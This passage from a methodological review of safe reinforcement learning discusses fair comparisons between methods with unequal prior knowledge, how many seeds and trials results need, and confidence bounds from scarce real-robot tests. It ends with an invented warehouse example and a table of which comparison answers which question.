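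Unequal prior knowledge can favour either the proposed method or the one it is compared with. It helped SPiDR against RAMU in 2025, but in SaGui's tests it helped a competing method that had an expert policy.

Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2026) follow most of the protocol in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent, SCARED, adapts to a new task using the record of its earlier attempts, without changing its neural network. They tuned the competing methods' settings, gave the main competing method the same history of rewards and costs, and reported how many training steps each method took. They also counted the cost of every episode during adaptation.

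In some tests of SCARED, the obstacles and goals were mostly near the centre of the map during training and mostly near the edges afterwards. This has a similar effect to degrading the simulator, because the training tasks no longer resemble the target. SCARED's cost still fell from episode to episode. The main competing method adapted more slowly in a simple grid, and its cost did not fall in the harder navigation tasks.

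### How many runs a comparison needs

*CRAX* trained every algorithm with 20 seeds on eight tasks, then calculated how the margin of error depends on the number of seeds. The 95% margin was about 90% of the average score with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five, and more seeds reduced it only a little further. On two tasks the margin was smaller with three seeds than with 20 because the first runs happened to agree, so a narrow margin from three seeds can be luck. By this standard, the Safety Gym study's three seeds per task are few for any single task, though averaging over 18 tasks helps.

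Extra trials of the same policy do not replace extra training seeds. In an example from *Beyond Imitation* (2026), which trains robots on a mixture of simulated and real experience, a robot succeeded in 2 of 32 trials in each of two sessions. The standard deviation between sessions is zero, but four successes in 64 trials are compatible with a true success rate from about 2% to 15%. Both sessions also used the same trained policy, so they don't show how a second training run would turn out. The paper acknowledges both limits.

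Shared starting knowledge can also make runs less independent. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports 25 runs that start from only five offline priors. If one prior contains a mistake, all the runs that use it may inherit the mistake, so the evidence may be closer to five independent runs than to 25.

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is a good model for reporting results. It trained its own method and seven others with the same ten seeds. For each seed, it used short tests to choose one saved version of the policy, then ran that version for 1,000 episodes. It calculated confidence intervals from ten results, one per seed, instead of treating all 10,000 episodes as independent. It also reported the largest violation and the safety rate of the worst seed, because an average can hide one dangerous policy among nine safe ones.

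Real trials are usually much scarcer than simulated ones. *DexDICE* (2026) first screened policies for a mobile robot with 250 trials per method in a simulator fitted to real driving records. It then ran only ten trials per method on the real robot and reported the two sets separately. Ten real trials without a collision would still be compatible with a collision rate of up to 26%. Pooling them with the simulated trials would make this bound look much tighter, but only by assuming that the simulator is accurate.

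### The dispute over unequal comparisons

On one view, comparing methods that start with different knowledge is meaningless. If engineers tell robot A which aisle is dangerous, its low violation count does not show that it learned anything. On the opposite view, the comparison is meaningful because users care about total harm and already have the knowledge. A warehouse owner with a good simulator has no reason to ignore it just to make the comparison fair.

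The first announcement of Go-Explore in 2018 started a similar debate over whether an algorithm should be allowed to restore saved states. Ecoffet and colleagues argue that most applications will involve training in a simulator, so algorithms should use simulators' capabilities. They also accept that some problems have no usable simulator, and propose separate benchmarks for problems with and without one. Ray and colleagues expected problems without a usable simulator to become common, which makes learning from scratch worth measuring in its own right.

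Comparisons between methods that start with different knowledge can still be informative. The difference between 1 violation and 400 is strong evidence about the two complete systems. It is misleading only when someone credits it to the selection step, because C achieved nearly the same result without a selection step.

The argument from the user's point of view is sound, but it supports comparing A with C rather than A with B. An owner who already has the simulator would not consider B. That owner has to decide whether to add selection, and only the comparison between A and C shows whether it is worth adding.

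| Comparison | Question it answers | Violations in the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | Is a simulator with selection better than starting from nothing? | 1 against 400 |
| C against B | Is the simulator worth building? | 3 against 400 |
| A against C | Is selection worth adding to the simulator? | 1 against 3, too few to tell |
| B against another method that starts from nothing | Which algorithm is best where no simulator exists? | Not tested |

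SEditor's tests belong in the last row, since its rivals also had to learn which states were unsafe.

An owner without a simulator also has to consider the cost of getting one. At 5 euros per bump, as before, C saves only 1,985 euros compared with B. If each violation is a collision with a person, B is unacceptable whatever the simulator costs, and so is C, with its three violations. The owner would then need evidence from far more than 10,000 real steps before trusting A.
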